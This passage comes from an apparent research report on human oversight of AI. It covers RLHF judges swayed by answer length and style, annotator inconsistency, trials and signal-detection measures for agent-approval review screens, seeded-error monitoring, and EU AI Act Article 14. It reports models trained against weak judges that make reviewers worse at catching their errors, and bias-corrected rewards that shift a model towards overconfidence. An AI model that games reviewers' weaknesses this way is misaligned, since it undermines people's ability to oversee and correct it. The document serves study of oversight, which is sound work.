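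Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They changed several things at once and didn't repeat the other two setups or the human study. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, including the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Part of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

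The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after the model is trained against a poor judge, but they are weak evidence about how often normal training has this effect. They also give teams a practical reason to let reviewers and reward models see the source material, since a judge without it must rely mostly on presentation.

### Verdicts without a settled preference

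Collecting more verdicts averages out reviewers' random errors but doesn't correct a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for longer answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that there is a more basic problem, because many recorded verdicts may not reflect a stable preference at all. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

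Ghafouri and colleagues based their main result on a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators also gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency wasn't just random noise around a shared average.

The 18.6% figure calls for caution, partly because it comes from simulated panels of only five annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, but 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Some verdicts would probably change however the annotators were divided.

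The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme with how much they vary in random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on a theme such as animal cruelty can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who notices the difference may look inconsistent. Removing such people could make the remaining group stricter without making it more reliable.

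A more direct comparison used only three pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair worded differently but meaning the same thing. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, notes that its annotators were all based in the United States and rated prompts rather than AI answers, so these rates may not apply to people comparing answers.

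Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objections that existing statistical models can handle inconsistent annotators, that the inconsistency is just inattention, and that it hardly affects the trained model. They reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and leans in one direction. But they accept that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better model.

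PRISM-X offers some evidence that people's preferences are stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with one's own statement, and 47% chose to edit theirs. People with stable general preferences can also score individual answers erratically.

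D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF falls short of the standards of survey research, including the standard that questions should measure what they are meant to. A team could start by repeating a few items and letting reviewers say they have no preference.

### Correcting for length and style

A correction tries to estimate how good an answer would seem if style made no difference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind Chatbot Arena, reports that the site's rankings changed after a correction for length and markdown. Arena does this by adding style to the comparison formula. For length alone, it becomes

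P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × (length of A − length of B)),

where c measures how strongly length affects votes. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, which belongs to the tool rather than the answer.

Suppose answer A is 200 characters longer than answer B and wins 60% of votes. If every extra 100 characters multiplies the odds of winning by 1.57, as in PRISM-X, correcting for length reduces A's share to 38%. But if half of that length effect came from useful detail, A's share should be 49%. The correction would then have removed some of A's quality along with its style, and we can't tell how much from the votes alone.

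In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extend the correction to emojis and emotional tone. They acknowledge that a positive tone may accompany better answers, in which case correcting for tone would penalise quality. Publishing both the raw and corrected rankings at least shows readers which models' positions depend on the correction.

Another risk of correcting the training reward is that the model can replace one appealing trait with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with and without a penalty for length.

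| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes extra words. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out a fact, so the shift towards confidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

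They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it to another trait. Some of the corrections may still have worked. A team can get better evidence by training a model with the corrected reward, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of old answers isn't enough, because the trained model may write answers unlike any in that set.

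### Judging outcomes or using a fixed format

Reviewers could instead judge advice after seeing what it led to. A traveller may like a cheerful hotel recommendation when reading it but rate it poorly after learning that the hotel has no lift. *RLHS* (2025) describes training in which evaluators see simulated outcomes before giving feedback. In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, this training produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback.

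Judging advice by its outcome can penalise good advice when the user is unlucky. It can also undervalue benefits the outcome doesn't reflect, such as a clear explanation that helps the user with the next decision. Simulated outcomes add their own errors, and *RLHS* notes that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many steps. Outcomes are therefore most useful when they arrive soon and depend mainly on the advice.

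A fixed format limits how much an answer can gain from its style. A team could require each answer to begin with its conclusion, followed by the evidence and any doubts, within 100 words. But a word limit can exclude an important exception, and a template can break up an argument that needs to be read in order. A length limit on the training examples also may not carry over to the trained model's answers. The original PRISM study instructed its models to answer in under 50 words, yet models trained on the preferences it collected wrote longer replies than the generic model.

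Another option is to have an AI rewrite every answer in the same plain style before reviewers see it, but this may hide signs that an answer is wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers often caught the pre-RLHF model's wrong answers because the arguments contradicted themselves, and a helpful rewriter might remove those contradictions.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes a way to measure this loss when an AI decides on complaints. The researchers make stronger and weaker versions of the same complaint and measure the gap between the AI's decisions on them, before and after rewriting. A review team could do the same with answers. If reviewers rate a well-supported answer 20 points above a poorly supported one in the original style, but only 12 points above after rewriting, the rewriting has removed 40% of their sensitivity to the evidence.

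Users will normally read the original answer, so its style still matters. A team could have some reviewers check the answer's facts in a standard format, alongside the sources, and ask others whether the original is clear and pleasant to read. Keeping the two scores separate would let the team decide how much style should count, instead of leaving that to how much it swayed the reviewers.

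## Testing a review interface before relying on it

Almost every display described so far helped on one measure but did little, or some harm, on another. Few of the experiments involved people doing their own jobs. A team can borrow ideas from this research, but it can find out whether a particular display works only by testing it with its own reviewers and material.

### Setting up a trial

The team should first name the decision that depends on the trial. "Should the consequence screen replace the log when an agent wants to send a file?" is a better question than "Is the new screen better?", which is too vague because a screen can be faster but less safe. The question is more useful if the team also writes down which result would decide it. For example, the team might switch screens if unsafe approvals fall by at least five percentage points and refusals of harmless requests rise by less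 than five points.

The team also has to agree on what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an AI that picks candidates for job interviews. Its maker promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the AI invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the maker's rule. But a reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. The team can't mark that reviewer right or wrong until it decides which standard applies.

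Next, the team plants known mistakes, called seeded errors, to measure how often reviewers catch problems. Each seeded error needs a harmless counterpart, such as the same report built from totals instead of raw invoice rows, so that the team can also measure how often reviewers object when nothing is wrong. Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 such pairs to test the software behind their consequence screen. They used 12 pairs during development and kept the other 24 for the test, so that they could not tune the software to the test cases.

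Two studies of AI systems that review scientific papers show how hard it is to plant errors of the right difficulty. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors, ten per paper. The first errors were so basic that the AI models' scores immediately reached the ceiling. Making better ones often meant deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its errors from subtle to blatant. Three of the systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught under 5% of even the blatant ones. The errors that are difficult for people may differ from those that are difficult for AI, so a team should first try its planted errors on a few reviewers and keep a range that some catch and others miss.

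The two screens should then contain the same facts and differ in only one feature. Hossain and colleagues' screens differed in several features, so a team that wanted to learn the effect of the short consequence statement alone would add only that statement to the log.

The tool should assign reviewers to screens at random. If reviewers choose, the most enthusiastic will probably try the new screen first. If one office gets the new screen and another keeps the old one, any difference between the offices will look like an effect of the display. Every seeded case should also appear equally often on both screens. The detective debates lacked this balance, because each story had only one speaking order.

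Before looking at any results, the team should settle its main outcome measures, the number of reviewers, and how it will handle unanswered requests. Otherwise, a team that likes the new screen will be tempted to emphasise whichever measure favours it.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer who refuses every request catches all the unsafe ones, so the catch rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer can tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability separately from how readily the reviewer objects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

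The theory supposes that each request arouses some amount of suspicion. For harmless requests, suspicion follows a bell curve, and for unsafe ones it follows the same curve shifted upwards. The reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. A hit is a refusal of an unsafe request, and a false alarm is a refusal of a harmless one. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

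d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of request apart. The threshold is

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]/2.

It is 0 when it lies midway between the curves, and positive when the reviewer leans towards approving.

With the chronological log, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 67.5% of unsafe requests and 12.5% of harmless ones. These percentages have z values of 0.45 and −1.15, so d' = 0.45 + 1.15 = 1.60. The same calculation for all four screens gives these results:

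| Screen | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d' | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones from the top row to the bottom, but they also became readier to refuse. If reviewers with the bare prompt had kept their sensitivity of 1.26 but refused as many harmless requests as those with the consequence screen, they would have caught 57% of unsafe requests instead of 45%. A greater readiness to refuse could therefore account for about 12 of the 31 percentage points between the two catch rates, and for about 3 of the 8 points between the log and the consequence screen.

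These estimates are rough. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d' between the log and the consequence screen would run from about −0.35 to 0.69. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to give a lower d' than a typical reviewer's. Calculating d' for each person is difficult because someone who sees six unsafe requests may well catch all or none of them, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%.

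A catch rate can change a lot with no change in sensitivity. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff catch 21.5% of errors when their automated checker breaks down, if they accept a 5% false alarm rate. If they accept a 20% rate, they catch 50.6%, but their sensitivity (d') is 0.86 in both cases. Anthropic didn't report a false alarm rate for its planted-command test, so the catch rate in that test could reflect either sensitivity or willingness to raise an alarm.

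Reviewers with low sensitivity need better evidence, more expertise or more time, while those with a badly placed threshold need clearer guidance on when to reject an output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI overseers. Overseers that read a detailed account of an agent's work still caught its errors, but some demanded more proof before accepting anything and so rejected correct work more often.

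A threshold of 0 isn't always best. If p is the share of unsafe requests, H the harm from approving one and D the cost of blocking a harmless one, the threshold with the lowest average cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)D/(pH)]/d'.

Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe and reviewers' sensitivity (d') is 1.77. If missing an unsafe request is 100 times as harmful as flagging a safe one, the best threshold is almost exactly 0, meaning no bias toward approving or flagging. If it is only 10 times as harmful, the best threshold is 1.3, and reviewers who use it catch only 34% of unsafe requests. A low catch rate can therefore be sensible if misses do relatively little harm, but a low false-alarm rate is not a good reason to praise a review screen when misses are very harmful.

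### How many reviewers?

To tell two approval rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

independent decisions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Reviewers approved 32.5% of unsafe requests with the log and 24.2% with the consequence screen. For these rates, n = 7.84 × 0.403/0.083², or about 460.

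Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because a cautious reviewer tends to be cautious every time. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always decides the same way. If each reviewer judges m unsafe requests, the team needs to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the approval study, each reviewer made six decisions. If ρ, the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer, is 0.1, the sample size multiplier is 1.5, so each group needs 690 decisions, or 115 reviewers. Hossain and colleagues had 20 reviewers per group, which gave them about a 22% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 percentage points. With so few reviewers, a result is significant only if the observed difference is about 14 points or more, so a significant result would have exaggerated a true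 difference of 8.

The ρ of 0.1 is an assumption, because Hossain and colleagues don't report the correlation. A pilot can provide a better estimate. The study would need 77 reviewers per group if ρ were 0 and about 190 if it were 0.3. With a ρ of 0.1, doubling the number of unsafe requests per person reduces the number of reviewers per group by only about 30%, from 115 to 81.

Showing that a screen does no harm can take even more people. Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that the consequence screen raised the share of harmless requests reviewers refused by five percentage points or more. If the false alarm rate is really 12.5% on both screens, ruling out a five-point increase with 80% power takes about 690 independent harmless decisions per group. With six harmless requests per reviewer and the same ρ, that is roughly 170 reviewers per group.

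Having each reviewer use both screens reduces these numbers, because it compares people with themselves. Half should start with one screen and half with the other. But someone who has seen the consequence statement may start looking for a file's history in the log as well, which would hide some of the statement's benefit.

Many teams have far fewer than 115 reviewers. With 20 per group, they can reliably detect only a large improvement, such as a fall in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to about 14%. A small trial is still useful for finding confusing labels or a screen that fails badly, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two screens are equally safe.

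### How a good result can mislead

Half of the requests in the approval study were unsafe, but at work people may see only one unsafe request in a hundred and become more willing to approve requests. Suppose reviewers with the consequence screen could still tell unsafe requests from harmless ones equally well (a d' of 1.77) but refused only 3% of harmless requests. They would catch 46% of unsafe requests instead of 76%. A trial should therefore include a long run of ordinary requests, even though this makes it slower and more expensive.

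Obvious errors also make a trial misleading. If reviewers catch nearly all of them with both screens, the trial can't show which screen is better, and managers may conclude from the high scores that both are safe.

Unlike hired testers, project owners care about their files and know which ones are important, but they also want the job finished, which could make them approve faster. It is hard to predict which influence is stronger, so the trial should use the people who will do the work, ideally on copies of their own projects.

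Reviewers may read more carefully on a new screen just because it is new. The team can check for this by comparing results from the first and last weeks of the test. If the new screen's advantage shrinks, novelty probably explains part of it.

Short test sessions can miss the effects of a heavy workload. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers rated the workload at 44 out of 100 for the log, 43 for the consequence screen and 27 for the bare prompt. People may tolerate the heavier workload for 20 minutes but start skimming when they face it all day.

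The average can also improve while the most dangerous cases get worse. Suppose a new screen reduces unsafe approvals from 30% to 20% for ordinary requests, which make up nine-tenths of the seeded errors, but raises them from 30% to 60% for database deletions, which make up the rest. The overall rate falls from 30% to 24%, so a team that checks only that figure might adopt the screen even though it doubles the rate of unsafe approvals for deletions.

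Checking every possible subgroup raises the risk of a false positive. If a screen has no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent subgroups will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The team should name in advance the few subgroups where a mistake would do the most harm, and include enough seeded errors in each.

### Checking reviewers after launch

The trial covers only one group of reviewers, one AI model and one period. After launch, the tool can continue the test by occasionally planting an error in normal work. The error must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it, so the tool shouldn't actually run a planted command or send a planted email.

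Suppose the reviewers handle 10,000 requests a month and the tool adds 50 seeded ones. If they refuse 38 of the 50, or 76%, the true catch rate could be from about 64% to 88%. One month's results can reveal a large drop in that rate but not a gradual decline. After a year, with 600 seeded requests, the margin is about 3 points either way.

Adding many more seeded unsafe requests would give faster answers but make the test less like the real work. If 100 of the 10,000 real requests are unsafe, 50 seeded ones already raise the number of unsafe requests by half, which could make reviewers more alert than usual. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, so the team should keep writing new ones. Telling staff that tests occur, but not when, seems fairer than secrecy. Punishing people for each miss would encourage them to refuse anything unusual, which raises the catch rate by lowering their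 threshold for refusal.

The tool also needs to measure false alarms. A second person can check random samples of both refusals and approvals without seeing the first verdict. The approvals may also contain real errors of a kind nobody thought to plant.

In tools for comparing answers, the team can keep the order random and repeat the swap test on a small sample. With 1,000 verdicts on randomly ordered answers, the share favouring the first answer has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If that share rises from 50% to 58% after a redesign, position has probably started to influence reviewers. In a ranked queue, swapping neighbouring items can show whether reviewers have stopped reading as far down.

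Reviewers' catch rate with an AI checker's help is a poor guide to their catch rate without it. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a model in which organisations decide how much practice to give their staff. The organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it stops routine practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The organisation with the least informative checker catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures were not observed, and they depend on the model's assumptions about skill loss and cost.

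There is some evidence of such a decline. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

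Gan and Gan argue that detection tests can reveal lost skill, automation bias and silent failures of the checker. The team could show some reviewers a seeded error that the checker has missed and show others the same error with the checker switched off. If the second group catches it far more often, reviewers in the first group are probably reassured when the checker flags nothing. If the checker stops flagging seeded errors that it used to flag, the checker itself has a fault.

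American nuclear reactor operators keep their active status only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and they take an operating test every year. A review team could likewise schedule some unaided work and test people on it, especially after the model or staff change.

### Three months of oversight work

Seeded errors can show that reviewers have become less careful, but not why. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

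The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive. They couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything, and several asked for a clearer standard. One noticed that they had treated the same thing as a problem in one chat and as "the opposite" in another. A seeded-error test would also have been difficult, because there was no agreed answer to score against.

In the ninth week, the researchers added a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors, and several ways to save, discuss or respond to them. They also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' feedback. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most, but remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't replace a visible link between feedback and the system's behaviour.

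The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The study relied on meetings, workshops and questionnaires, so it did not measure whether the changes helped tutors find errors. The filter could have made errors harder to find. Seven of the eight tutors valued being able to focus on the more stimulating chats, but an assistant can also make mistakes in dull ones. A team that adds such a filter should still assign some conversations at random.

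Tutors' questionnaire answers also conflicted with what they said in the discussions. They said that sharing conversations gave them a sense of community, yet all but one rated the task either as sociable as before or less so. With only eight people, this may be chance, or the new page may have made them notice what was missing.

### What Article 14 requires

European law will require attention to these problems for some systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain uses in education, hiring and asylum. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the developers of such systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias and requires that the system enable overseers to "remain aware of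 the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

The law's definition is broader than the one in psychology experiments because it covers over-reliance in general and doesn't mention contrary evidence. The law refers to awareness and sets no limit on how often reviewers may wrongly follow the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat this as a duty to display a notice. They argue that a notice alone shouldn't be enough, because the same article of the law requires effective oversight.

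Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong approval doesn't show automation bias, since a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look at the instructions reviewers received or time stamps showing how quickly they decided. They also point out that the duty falls explicitly on providers, although the organisation using the system controls other causes of the bias, such as workload.

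Focusing on one bias could encourage overcorrection. A provider could reduce wrongly accepted outputs just by making reviewers more willing to reject any output. In signal detection terms, this shifts the reviewers' threshold without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It also harms people whose correct decisions get overturned. Measuring false alarms, where reviewers reject correct outputs, would reveal the problem.

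*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, checking for example that overseers have been warned about over-reliance and that there is a stop button, or run an experiment to test whether overseers detect errors. Checklists are cheap, but a system can pass one even if its overseers miss most mistakes. Experiments give better evidence but need expertise and money, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

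Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some in education. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

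One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had by then published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have no official figure for how many errors an effective overseer must catch or how many false alarms are acceptable.
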